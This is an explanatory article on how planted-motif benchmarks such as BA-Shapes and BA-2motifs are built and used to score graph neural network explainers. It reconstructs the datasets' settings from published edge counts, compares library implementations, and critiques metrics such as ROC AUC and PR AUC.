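# Planting motifs in random graphs to test whether model explanations recover the true causes of predictions

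## What does planting a motif in a random graph test?

A planted-motif test checks whether a method for explaining a machine-learning model picks out the right part of an input graph. An experimenter generates a random graph, inserts a small fixed pattern called a motif, and makes the correct label depend on that motif. The experimenter then trains a model to predict the label, applies the explanation method, and checks whether it highlights the motif. People seldom know which part of a real graph is responsible for its label, but in this test the experimenter knows because they planted it. Most later work has followed the approach in *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019).

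### Graphs and the networks that classify them

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. Nodes can carry features, such as an atom's element. Node classification means predicting a label for each node, such as which sport a person in the network will take up. Graph classification means predicting one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

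In a small example, the motif is a five-node "house" with a roof node R, two nodes A and B at the eaves, and two floor nodes, C under A and D under B. It has six edges: R–A, R–B, A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D. Another edge joins C to a random graph of seven nodes and six edges with no closed loops, so the whole graph has twelve nodes and thirteen edges. A five-node cycle replaces the house in half of the experimenter's graphs. The cycle is the house without the edge A–B. Each graph's label is "house" or "cycle".

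A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers for each node, called the node's representation, and revises these lists layer by layer. In every layer each node receives messages from its neighbours. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, write one layer in essentially this form:

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_v^{(\ell-1)}, h_u^{(\ell-1)}) : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

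Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $\ell$, and $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. MSG computes a message from a pair of neighbouring nodes. AGG combines the messages regardless of order, for example by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and UPDATE merges the result with the node's previous representation. For graph classification, the model then pools all the nodes' final representations, often by summing them, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

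The formula limits how far information can travel. Before the first layer, a node's representation depends on that node alone. Each layer mixes in the neighbours' representations, which extends the dependence by one step, so a model with $L$ layers gives each node a receptive field of $L$ steps. In the example, the roof node R receives information from A and B after one layer, from C and D after two, and from the first node outside the house after three. The floor edge C–D also needs the third layer to affect R, even though both of its ends are within reach after two.

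A model's receptive field limits what it can learn. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) includes a task with two identical houses in each graph, where the label depends on whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold. Average test accuracy was 0.62 with a receptive field of two steps and 1.00 with five. The receptive field also limits what an explanation needs to include because, as Ying and colleagues point out, a node's receptive field contains everything that can influence the prediction for that node.

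### What an explainer returns

An explainer takes a trained model and one of its predictions and returns an explanation mask, a list with one importance score for each node, edge or feature. The scores in a soft mask are graded. Keeping only the few highest-scoring items turns it into a hard mask, which marks each item yes or no.

Two surveys, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, and Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, sort the methods by how they arrive at the scores:

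- Gradient methods compute how fast the model's output changes as each input number changes, and treat a steep slope as importance.
- Mask-learning methods give each edge or node a weight, usually between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights so that the prediction survives while as little of the graph as possible remains.
- Decomposition methods start from the output score and divide it backwards, layer by layer, until each part of the input holds a share.
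- Surrogate methods make many altered copies of the input, record the model's output for each, and fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, that a person can read.
- Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change to the graph that alters the prediction.

The correct explanation can differ between these families. Deleting edge A–B from the example turns the house into a cycle, so a counterfactual method could correctly return only that edge, while a mask-learning method could correctly return all six edges of the house. *QGShap* (2025), which introduces an explainer that runs on quantum hardware, treats pinpointing this one "house edge" as a separate test. Most planted-motif tests count the whole motif as the correct answer.

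### The random part

The house needs a graph to sit in, called the base graph. The oldest recipe is the Erdős–Rényi graph: fix the number of nodes, then join each pair independently with the same probability $p$. Most nodes end up with a similar number of edges. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, objected in 1999 that many real networks have hubs, which this recipe practically never produces. Their alternative grows the graph one node at a time. Each newcomer brings $m$ edges, and the probability that it links to existing node $i$ is

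$$\Pi(k_i) = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of edges node $i$ already has. A node with three edges is three times as likely to attract the newcomer as a node with one. In a large graph the share of nodes with $k$ edges falls off as $2m^2/k^3$, so nodes with ten times as many edges are a thousand times rarer. That is rare, but far commoner than in an Erdős–Rényi graph, where the frequency drops exponentially. Graphs whose edge counts follow a power law of this kind go by the name "scale-free".

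The base graph in the example is a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph with $m = 1$. It starts with two connected nodes, and five more are added with one edge each.

Experimenters commonly use BA base graphs, which are better understood as a convention that supplies some hubs and some clutter. The case for their realism is weak. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that recent work has questioned how common scale-free networks are, and that BA graphs differ significantly from other random graphs with a power-law distribution of edges.

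### The four steps

Fontanesi and colleagues describe the usual procedure in four steps. The first is to obtain graphs with known explanations. In the house example, the experimenter might generate a thousand graphs, half with a house and half with a cycle, each on a new random base. The experimenter stores each graph with a ground-truth mask, the yes/no list that marks the motif's edges. The mask for a house graph has thirteen entries, with a one for each of the six house edges and a zero for each of the other seven. Every node gets the same feature value, so only the graph's structure carries information about the label.

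The experimenter then trains a GNN on most of the graphs and confirms that it classifies nearly all of the rest correctly.

The experimenter then runs the explainer on the trained model and a held-out house graph, which produces thirteen scores. Suppose the six highest scores are for R–A, R–B, A–B, A–C, B–D and the edge that joins C to the base graph, while C–D scores low.

Finally, the experimenter compares the scores with the ground-truth mask. This explainer found five of the six house edges and chose one outside edge instead of the sixth. Ying and colleagues treated the comparison as a classification problem, in which the motif's edges are the positives and the explainer's scores are the predictions. The same comparison works with nodes. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) counts the five motif nodes as positives and every other node as a negative,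 scores each test graph separately and averages the results.

A node-classification version differs mainly in the labels. The experimenter attaches many houses to one large base graph, and the model predicts whether each node is in the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside all of them.

### Why researchers resorted to artificial graphs

Real graphs rarely come with known reasons for their labels. A laboratory test can show that a molecule causes mutations without showing which atoms are responsible. Fontanesi and colleagues say that real test sets are scarce because marking the responsible part of a graph takes an expert in the field. Most existing sets, they add, come from chemistry, where experts already know that certain groups of atoms are toxic. The reasons for labels are also hard to identify in images and text. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution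 for Graph Neural Networks*, describe the human judgment this requires as expensive and unreliable.

Judging explanations by eye had already proved unreliable for images. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how researchers spent years refining saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its importance, and compared them mostly by how sensible they looked. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested the methods on models with randomised weights and on models trained on random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed, while the others produced much the same maps whether or not the model had learned anything.

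Another option is to delete the highlighted part of the graph and see whether the prediction changes. This doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, but Chaszczewicz describes a problem with it, citing a 2021 critique by Faber and colleagues. Suppose a class means "contains motif X or motif Y", and a graph contains both. Deleting either one doesn't change the prediction, so each motif looks unimportant, although the model uses both. Deletion also produces graphs unlike any in the training data, and the model's output on those may mean little. Planting a motif avoids these problems because the experimenter can score the explanation without altering the graph.

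### The argument behind the score

A score on planted motifs is a number about overlap. To get from there to a conclusion about the explainer takes an argument, and papers seldom write it out. It has four premises:

1. The label depends on the planted motif.
2. The trained model learned to use the motif.
3. Nobody can find the motif without consulting the model.
4. The score measures agreement between the explanation mask and the motif.

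If all four premises hold, an explainer that scores high must have extracted the motif from the model, and one that scores low missed something the model was using. Both conclusions depend on the premise that the model uses the motif. Only the conclusion about high scores also depends on the motif being impossible to find without the model, because otherwise the explainer might have found it from the shape of the graph.

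The experimenter controls whether the label depends on the motif, since the generator assigns the label. It takes more care to control which other features of the graph correlate with the label. In the example, a graph with a house has thirteen edges and a graph with a cycle has twelve, so a model could predict the label from the number of edges alone. The two-house task in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* avoids this problem because both classes contain exactly two houses and graph size carries no information about the label.

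It is harder to establish whether the model uses the motif, and experimenters usually infer this from accuracy. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) makes the inference unusually explicit. Its GNNs reached perfect test accuracy on synthetic patterns, and it concludes that differences between explainers "reflect explanation behavior rather than predictive failure". Perfect accuracy does rule out predictive failure, but it doesn't show how the model gets its answers.

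A model can classify the graphs in the example perfectly without representing the house at all. If every node has the feature 1 and a single layer adds up the incoming messages, each node ends up with its number of neighbours. The sum over all nodes is twice the number of edges, which is 26 for a graph with a house and 24 for a graph with a cycle, so a threshold of 25 separates the two classes. A faithful explanation of this model would give all thirteen edges of a graph with a house the same score, and the planted-motif test would rate that explanation no better than guessing.

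The example also fails the remaining requirement. Its base graph has no closed loops, so a few lines of code that search for loops would find the house without the model. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) warns of all these failures in existing test sets: models that rely on some other rationale, models that predict poorly, and motifs that a trivial baseline can recover.

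Any reasonable agreement formula measures overlap with the mask the experimenter wrote down. The experimenter still has to decide whether that mask should contain six edges or only A–B.

### True to the data, true to the model

The premise about the model relies on a distinction that *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) drew for tabular data. An explanation is true to the model if it credits the inputs that the trained model uses, and true to the data if it credits the inputs that are informative about the outcome in the world, whether or not the model uses them.

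Shapley values, a technique from game theory, divide a model's output among its inputs. The interventional version breaks the correlations between inputs and gives no credit to an input that the model ignores. The observational version keeps those correlations, so it also credits inputs that are merely correlated with the ones the model uses. In a comparison of the two, researchers trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with waist size and other inputs that the model did have.

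Which version is better depends on what the user wants to learn. A person refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to. In a simulation with real loan records, changing the inputs that the interventional version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the observational version ranked highest. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the biology rather than about the model. To imitate that case, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and built an artificial drug response from them. They then trained a linear model of a kind that tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. The observational version recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional version did.

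That gene experiment is effectively a planted-cause test, and its result should worry anyone who uses planted motifs to judge explainers. The method that scored higher assigns importance to genes the model doesn't use, so a researcher who relied on that score to choose a method for learning how the model worked would have chosen the wrong one.

A planted motif is also a fact about the data, while researchers who run these tests mostly want to know whether explainers are faithful to the model. The two match when the model uses the motif. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) considers this too much to assume. It argues that explanations must reflect "the model's behavior, not the oracle", where the oracle is whatever supplied the correct labels, and it replaces planted motifs with measures that use only the explainer and the model. This argument is right for the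 network that counts edges, since a mask that highlights the house would get a perfect score but completely misdescribe the model.

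## How are the standard test graphs built?

Five artificial datasets recur throughout this literature. Ying and colleagues introduced BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, each a single large graph for node classification. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) added BA-2motifs, a collection of small graphs for graph classification, and used it to test PGExplainer, which trains one neural network to produce masks for many predictions.

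The written recipes are short, and some of their numbers are wrong. But Luo and colleagues also published node and edge totals for all five datasets, which are precise enough to recover most of the settings.

### BA-Shapes

To build BA-Shapes, an experimenter takes these steps:

1. Grow a BA graph of 300 nodes, in which each newcomer brings $m = 5$ edges.
2. Make 80 houses.
3. Join each house to a different node of the base graph with a single edge, the link.
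4. Add a few noise edges between randomly chosen pairs of nodes that have no edge yet.
5. Label each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base graph, which makes four classes.
6. Give every node the same feature value.

The correct explanation of a house node's label is the six edges of that node's house. The edge linking the house to the base graph counts as wrong, as do the noise edges and all edges within the base graph.

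Ying and colleagues don't state $m$, and they give the number of noise edges as "0.1N", which is 70 if N is the number of nodes. The Deep Graph Library (DGL), an open-source toolkit for GNNs, has its own BA-Shapes generator, which defaults to $m = 5$ and a noise rate of 0.01. The documentation of DGL's *BAShapeDataset* defines that rate as a share of the existing edges, not of the nodes.

The published edge count matches 20 noise edges, not 70. A BA graph with these settings has $(300 - 5) \times 5 = 1{,}475$ edges. The houses add 480 and the links add 80, for a total of 2,035. One per cent of that, rounded down, is 20 noise edges, which brings the total to 2,055. Graph software usually stores each edge twice, once in each direction, which gives the 4,110 edges that Luo and colleagues report. With 70 noise edges, the count would have been 4,210.

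The difference between 20 and 70 noise edges matters, even in a graph of about 2,000 edges, because most noise edges touch a motif. The houses contain 400 of the 700 nodes, and about 82% of the node pairs available for a noise edge include at least one house node. Adding 20 noise edges therefore puts about 16 on the 80 houses, while adding 70 would put about 57 there.

Ying and colleagues write that they attach the houses to randomly selected nodes. DGL's description repeats this, but its code spaces the houses evenly, at base nodes 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 237. Even spacing is also the default in a public copy of the original generator. Nodes are numbered in the order they joined the graph, and early nodes tend to become hubs, so some houses are always attached to the biggest hubs and the 62 newest nodes never get one. The link always joins the house at the same one of the two nodes where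 the roof meets the walls.

### BA-Community

BA-Community consists of two BA-Shapes graphs joined by 350 random edges. Each node has ten feature values drawn from normal distributions. The first two values centre on −1 in one community and on +1 in the other. The remaining eight centre on 0 in both, so they don't help predict a node's label. The label combines the node's role with its community, which gives eight classes.

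A model therefore needs the structure to tell a roof from a floor and the features to tell one community from the other. The edge mask covers only the structure, so the correct answer is still the six edges of one house.

The published edge count for BA-Community also adds up. Two graphs of 2,055 edges each, plus 350 edges between them, make 4,460, or 8,920 counted in both directions. This requires $m = 5$, but DGL's *BACommunityDataset* defaults to $m = 4$, which yields only 3,872 edges, 13% fewer. The discrepancy seems to come from the original generator. In its public copy, the BA-Community function passes 4 to the BA-Shapes function, which ignores that value and uses 5, whereas DGL's version uses the 4.

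### Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid

The base graph of Tree-Cycles is a balanced binary tree rather than a random graph. Every node above the bottom row has two children, and the tree extends eight steps down from its root, so it has 511 nodes and 510 edges. The motifs are six-node cycles. All features are constant, and the model only has to classify each node as part of a motif or part of the tree. For a node in a cycle, the correct explanation is the cycle's six edges.

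Ying and colleagues describe 80 cycles. With six nodes per cycle and 511 nodes in the base graph, that would give $511 + 80 \times 6 = 991$ nodes. But Luo and colleagues list 871 nodes, which corresponds to 60 cycles. DGL also uses 60 by default.

The tree, 60 cycles and 60 links together have 930 edges, but the published total is 975. The gap arises because DGL's code gives a cycle a second link to a nearby tree node about half the time, a detail neither paper mentions. If 36 of the 60 cycles got a second link, there would be 966 edges, and 1% noise would add nine more to make 975. Thirty-six is slightly above the expected 30 but well within chance variation.

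Each of these second links closes another loop, which runs from the cycle through part of the tree and back. The tree nodes on that loop are still labelled "tree", so a model that labelled nodes only by whether they lie on a loop would get them wrong. This makes the task slightly harder than it appears from the recipe.

Tree-Grid uses the same tree with 80 three-by-three grids. Each grid has nine nodes and twelve edges, and all twelve edges count as correct. According to Ying and colleagues, it differs from Tree-Cycles only in the motif. In DGL's code, it also has a single link per motif and a noise rate of 10%, ten times that of the other graphs. The totals match the code: 510 tree edges, 960 grid edges and 80 links make 1,550, and 155 noise edges bring this to 1,705, or 3,410 counting both directions.

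About 128 of those 155 noise edges touch a grid, so the average grid has more than one, while most houses in BA-Shapes have none. Ying and colleagues call Tree-Grid the hardest of their datasets. If it is, a comparison with Tree-Cycles can't show whether the grid's shape or the extra noise makes it harder.

The original code also includes a BA graph with grids, which Ying and colleagues do not list among their datasets. Other researchers call it BA-Grid.

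### BA-2motifs

BA-2motifs has the same design as the earlier house-or-cycle example. Luo and colleagues assign label 0 to graphs containing a house and label 1 to graphs containing a cycle, and every node has the same ten feature values. The correct explanation is the motif's edges, six for a house and five for a cycle.

Luo and colleagues give the number of graphs as 800 in their text and 1,000 in their table. The table is correct. It lists 25,000 nodes, which is 25 per graph for 1,000 graphs, but 800 graphs of equal size would need an impossible 31.25 nodes each. The file that the libraries distribute also contains 1,000 graphs. Luo and colleagues use 80% of each dataset for training, so the 800 may be the training set.

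The size of the base graph and $m$ aren't stated, but both follow from the totals. A 25-node graph with a five-node motif has 20 nodes left for the base. The average graph has 25.7 edges, while a 20-node BA base with $m = 2$ would have 36 on its own. So $m$ must be 1, and the base has 19 edges and no cycles.

With one link each, a house graph should then have 26 edges and a cycle graph 25, which comes to 25,500 for the whole dataset. The published total is 25,696, and the recipe doesn't account for the other 196 edges, about one for every five graphs. If they are in the cycle graphs, many of those graphs have as many edges as a house graph, so a model can't separate the classes perfectly by counting edges. It still can if the extra edges are all in the house graphs.

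The table rebuilds all five totals, counting each edge once. The noise column for BA-2motifs holds the unexplained remainder.

| Dataset | Nodes | Base edges | Motif edges | Links | Noise edges | Total | Published total, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 300 + 80 × 5 = 700 | 1,475 | 480 | 80 | 20 | 2,055 | 4,110 |
| BA-Community | 2 × 700 = 1,400 | 2,950 | 960 | 160 | 40, plus 350 between communities | 4,460 | 8,920 |
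| Tree-Cycles | 511 + 60 × 6 = 871 | 510 | 360 | 60 + 36 | 9 | 975 | 1,950 |
| Tree-Grid | 511 + 80 × 9 = 1,231 | 510 | 960 | 80 | 155 | 1,705 | 3,410 |
| BA-2motifs | 1,000 × 25 = 25,000 | 19,000 | 5,500 | 1,000 | 196 | 25,696 | 51,392 |

### What current libraries generate

Few researchers now write a generator from scratch. Most can get one from DGL or PyTorch Geometric, two widely used GNN libraries, but graphs with the same name differ noticeably between the two.

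PyTorch Geometric's explainer_dataset module lets the user choose a base graph generator, a motif and the number of copies to attach. The code picks a different base node at random for each copy, attaches the motif there, and returns the graph with ground-truth masks for nodes and edges. To imitate BA-Shapes, the documentation suggests a 300-node BA graph with $m = 5$ and 80 house motifs.

The result differs slightly from BA-Shapes. It has no noise edges, and the link can attach to any of the house's five nodes, whereas in BA-Shapes it always attaches at the eaves. On average, a fifth of the houses are linked at the roof and two fifths at the floor. The varied attachment points change the classification task. In BA-Shapes, noise edges aside, every roof node has exactly two edges, but in this version some have three, the same number as an eaves node without a link.

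The generator also leaves out node features, which the user has to supply because a GNN needs some input. If the user gives every node a 1, as in the original, and the model averages incoming messages rather than summing them, it can't distinguish a roof from a hub. The average of identical messages is the same however many there are, so every node that has a neighbour ends each layer with the same representation.

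The edge mask marks the edges of all 80 houses at once, which can cause trouble with deep models. If the base nodes of two houses are neighbours, the houses' linked eaves nodes are three steps apart, so a three-layer model's prediction for one of them can't depend on the edges inside the other house. A four-layer model's prediction can, and the evaluator then has to decide whether those edges count as correct. The library's mask counts them as correct by default.

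PyTorch Geometric also has an older BA-Shapes class, now deprecated. The copy packaged by the Linux distribution Debian, *ba_shapes.py*, links every house at the eaves, adds no noise and gives each node ten feature values of 1. It also lists 60 nodes to explain, one per house from the 21st house on, and each is the eaves node that holds the link. A score on this list therefore doesn't measure how well the explainer does on roofs and floors.

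DGL stays closer to the original in its noise and its placement of houses, but it stores each edge of the four node-classification graphs in only one direction, so BA-Shapes has 2,055 stored edges instead of 4,110. A GNN in DGL sends messages along the stored direction. Both house edges at the roof node point away from it, so the node receives no messages unless a noise edge happens to end there. Without such a noise edge, no edge can influence the node's prediction, and the faithful explanation is an empty mask, even though the ground truth has six edges. Users who know about this can avoid it by adding the reverse edges before training.

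| BA-Shapes version | Base nodes that get a house | Where the link meets the house | Noise edges | Node features | Directions stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGL | Every third node, up to 237 | Eaves | 1% of edges | One constant | One |
| PyTorch Geometric, deprecated class | Random, or evenly spaced on request | Eaves | None | Ten constants | Both |
| PyTorch Geometric, current generator | Random | Any node | None | None | Both |

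Copies of the same original code differ elsewhere too. In GOOD, a library for testing GNNs on data unlike their training data, the attachment function attaches each house by its roof and omits the second link for cycles.

BA-2motifs has fared better because both libraries distribute the original 1,000 graphs as a file. For creating variations, the documentation for PyTorch Geometric's *BA2MotifDataset* suggests a base of 25 nodes. This may come from misreading the published 25 as the size of the base, when it includes the motif. Graphs made this way have 30 nodes, so the motif makes up a sixth of each graph instead of a fifth.

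### What the mismatches do to comparisons

Later papers can repeat wrong numbers from the original description of a test graph. Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, describe BA-Shapes with 70 random edges and Tree-Cycles with 80 cycles. Both figures match the text by Ying and colleagues, but neither matches the published totals. A reader can't tell from such a description whether the researchers loaded the released graphs and copied the wording, or built new graphs using the stated numbers.

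The difference matters when comparing scores across papers. If one paper's explainer scores a few points higher on "BA-Shapes" than another's, the explainer may be better, or its graph may have had no noise edges. A score copied from another paper leaves this doubt even when the dataset name and node count match, because all three versions in the table above have 700 nodes. Running both explainers on the same stored graph removes it.

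Using 20 noise edges rather than 70 probably changes scores a little. One-way edges or missing features are more serious because they can change what the model is able to compute, and therefore the problem the explainer has to solve. The sources also number the classes differently, which is a smaller problem. Luo and colleagues number the top, middle and bottom of a house 1, 2 and 3, while DGL uses those numbers for the middle, bottom and top. A model learns equally well either way, but a researcher who explains only "class 1" will get top nodes from one source and middle nodes from the other.

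Each of the four node-classification datasets is a single graph, so even when the dataset is reproduced exactly, a score on it reflects only one draw of the base and the noise. Ying and colleagues split the graph's nodes 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, so a test node usually has other nodes from its house in the training set. Luo and colleagues ran PGExplainer ten times per dataset and reported the spread, but because all ten runs used the same graph, the spread measures only how much the explainer varies. To measure how much the score would change on another BA graph with another 80 houses, an experimenter has to generate more graphs. Later generators, including BA-MultiShapes, Spurious-Motif and ShapeGGen, make this easier and also plant motifs under other rules.

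## How is an explanation scored against the planted motif?

An explanation is scored by comparing its mask with a ground-truth mask. There are several formulas for this comparison, and the same explanation can score 0.98 by one and zero by another.

### Scores that need a cut-off

Precision, recall and the Jaccard index compare two yes/no masks, so an evaluator first turns a soft mask into a hard one by keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring edges. If $T_k$ is the set of edges kept and $P$ is the set of motif edges, then

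$$\mathrm{Precision@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap P|}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{Recall@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap P|}{|P|}, \qquad \mathrm{Jaccard} = \frac{|T_k \cap P|}{|T_k \cup P|}$$

Precision is the share of the edges kept by the explainer that belong to the motif. Recall is the share of the motif's edges that the explainer kept. The Jaccard index, or intersection over union, divides the number of edges in both the explanation and the motif by the number in at least one of them.

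The explainer in the earlier house example kept five of the six house edges, plus the edge that links the house to the base graph. Its precision and recall are both 5/6, or 0.83. They are always equal when $k$ is the number of edges in the motif. Seven edges appear in at least one of the two masks, so the Jaccard index is 5/7, or 0.71. Some papers instead report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index, so both scores rank any two explanations the same way.

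### Scores that use the whole ranking

ROC AUC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside the motif. With $N$ for the set of edges outside the motif and $s_e$ for the score of edge $e$,

$$\mathrm{ROC\ AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{n \in N} \Big( \mathbb{1}[s_p > s_n] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_p = s_n] \Big)$$

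Ties count as half, so a mask that gives every edge the same score gets 0.5. Random scores also average 0.5.

For PR AUC, the evaluator calculates precision and recall at every possible cut-off, plots one against the other, and measures the area under the curve. A common estimate of that area is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where motif edges appear:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{e \in P} \mathrm{Precision@}\mathrm{rank}(e)$$

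An explainer that ranks every motif edge above every other edge scores 1 on both.

### What happens when motif edges are rare

Suppose a node's receptive field contains 600 edges, six of which form the motif. The explainer ranks twelve wrong edges at the top, then the six motif edges, then the other 582. Each motif edge outranks 582 of the 594 wrong edges, so the ROC AUC is 582/594, or 0.98. The motif edges are in positions 13 to 18, which gives

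$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{13} + \frac{2}{14} + \frac{3}{15} + \frac{4}{16} + \frac{5}{17} + \frac{6}{18}\right) \approx 0.22$$

A person who looked at the top six edges would see no part of the motif. The other scores depend on the cut-off:

| Edges kept | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Share of all 600 edges marked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
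| 150 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

ROC AUC is high here because most comparisons are with the 582 edges at the bottom of the ranking. If the evaluator scored all 2,055 edges of BA-Shapes and ranked the unreachable ones last, ROC AUC would rise to 0.994, while average precision would stay at 0.22. Evaluators should therefore leave out edges that the model can't reach.

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) trained three-layer GNNs on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles and applied GNNExplainer, Ying and colleagues' mask-learning method. For the nodes at the eaves of a house motif, which they call shoulder nodes, the explanations had an average ROC AUC of 0.98 but an average PR AUC of 0.51.

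| Node explained | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Recall at 6 edges | Recall at 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Eaves of a house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Floor of a house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Himmelhuber and colleagues conclude that ROC AUC is too optimistic and recommend PR AUC. This is good advice for the house motifs, since one explainer had a nearly perfect ROC AUC even though its six top-ranked edges left out about half of the motif.

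But PR AUC can mislead too, because its chance level depends on how common motif edges are. Random scores have an expected average precision of about 0.02 in the 600-edge example and about 0.32 in a 26-edge house graph from BA-2motifs. So an average precision of 0.22 is about eleven times chance in the first graph and below chance in the second.

GNNExplainer had a much higher ROC AUC on the eaves nodes of houses than on cycle nodes, but its PR AUC was slightly higher on cycle nodes (0.55 against 0.51). Each cycle is attached to a sparse tree, so a three-layer model can reach at most 16 edges from a cycle node if the cycle has one link and there are no noise edges or other motifs nearby. Six of those edges belong to the cycle, and random scores on 16 edges would average a PR AUC of about 0.47, so 0.55 is not much better than guessing. An eaves node's receptive field can contain hundreds of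 edges, which makes 0.51 a much stronger result.

ROC AUC is better for comparing graphs of different sizes, because its chance level is always 0.5. Average precision is more informative about the few edges a person would look at. Reporting both, along with a random explainer's scores on the same graphs, avoids most of these problems.

### "Accuracy" has meant several things

Papers on planted motifs often report "explanation accuracy", but they have used "accuracy" for at least four different quantities:

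- Ying and colleagues score edges as a classification problem but give no formula. Luo and colleagues follow the same set-up and calculate the AUC.
- The "graph explanation accuracy" of Agarwal and colleagues is the Jaccard index.
- Himmelhuber and colleagues report that the paper introducing CF-GNNExplainer, a counterfactual method, counts the proportion of explanations that are "correct".
- *GANExplainer* (2023) measures how well the GNN's predictions hold up when it receives only the explanation. An explanation could miss most of the motif and still do well on this.

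Classification accuracy, the share of edges marked correctly, would be a poor choice. In the 600-edge example, a mask that marks six wrong edges scores 0.98, and one that marks nothing scores 0.99. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) note in *BAGEL*, a collection of tests for GNN explainers, that accuracy is falsely optimistic when explanations are small. For comparisons with human reasons, they use F1 for hard masks and PR AUC for soft ones.

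They also object to the word "accurate", because an explanation can match what people expect without matching how the model works. They call a match with people's expectations "plausibility". Fontanesi and colleagues use the same word for the ROC AUC of a node mask.

An AUC can measure something other than recovery of the planted motif if it uses a different ground truth. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports an AUC for robustness to noise that treats the explainer's own top $k$ edges on the graph before the noise as the ground truth. An explainer that picked the same wrong edges before and after the noise would get a perfect score.

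### The cut-off can leak the answer

GNNExplainer's setting $K_M$ limits the size of its explanations. Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the ground truth on artificial graphs and to 10 on real ones. They describe the limit as a number of nodes in one sentence and a number of edges in the next, so the limit for a house motif could be five nodes or six edges.

Himmelhuber and colleagues object that limiting the explanation to the motif's size leaks information about the answer, since someone explaining a real prediction doesn't know how large the true explanation is. With a limit of 10 edges, an explainer that ranked all six house edges first would still return four wrong ones, for a precision of 0.6.

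Many papers use the true motif's size when producing or scoring explanations. Luo and colleagues draw their example explanations with as many edges as the motif has, and so does *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021). *GInX-Eval* (2023) derives what it calls optimal thresholds from the size of the true mask. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) gives every explainer the number of nodes in the true explanation and the number of separate motifs.

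The leak makes the pictures look better than they should and inflates any score that needs a cut-off. It doesn't affect a ROC AUC or an average precision calculated from the full soft mask, so it can't account for high published AUCs.

A cut-off set without regard to the motif's size can also distort the score. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods* (2021) scores BA-Shapes by the recall in the top five edges. If all six house edges count as correct, even a perfect explainer can recover only five of them, for a recall of 83%.

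When Himmelhuber and colleagues raised the cut-off from six edges to 20, recall for eaves nodes rose from 0.51 to 0.82. But the motif has only six edges, so precision can't exceed 6/20, or 0.30, and a recall of 0.82 implies a precision of about 0.25. The rise to 0.97 for cycle nodes is even less informative, because a cut-off of 20 often keeps the node's whole receptive field.

Trimming an explanation can also change what the model predicts. When Himmelhuber and colleagues passed the trimmed explanations for BA-Shapes back to the model, the predicted class changed for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations, 39% of CF-GNNExplainer's and 18% of PGExplainer's.

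CF-GNNExplainer is a counterfactual method, so the edges it returns needn't be enough to produce the prediction on their own, and the 39% isn't necessarily a failure. GNNExplainer is designed to preserve the prediction, yet with six edges kept, 66% of its explanations for roof nodes changed it. Roof nodes also had the highest recall at that cut-off, so good overlap with the motif doesn't guarantee that an explanation will pass this check, a simple form of fidelity test.

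### Remedies for the cut-off problem

Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest checking whether each trimmed explanation flips the model's prediction and, if it does, moving on to the next-best explanation. This guarantees that the final explanation preserves the prediction, but the score then measures the explainer and this filter together. They also suggest testing which parts of the house are enough to produce the prediction, instead of assuming that the ground truth is the whole house.

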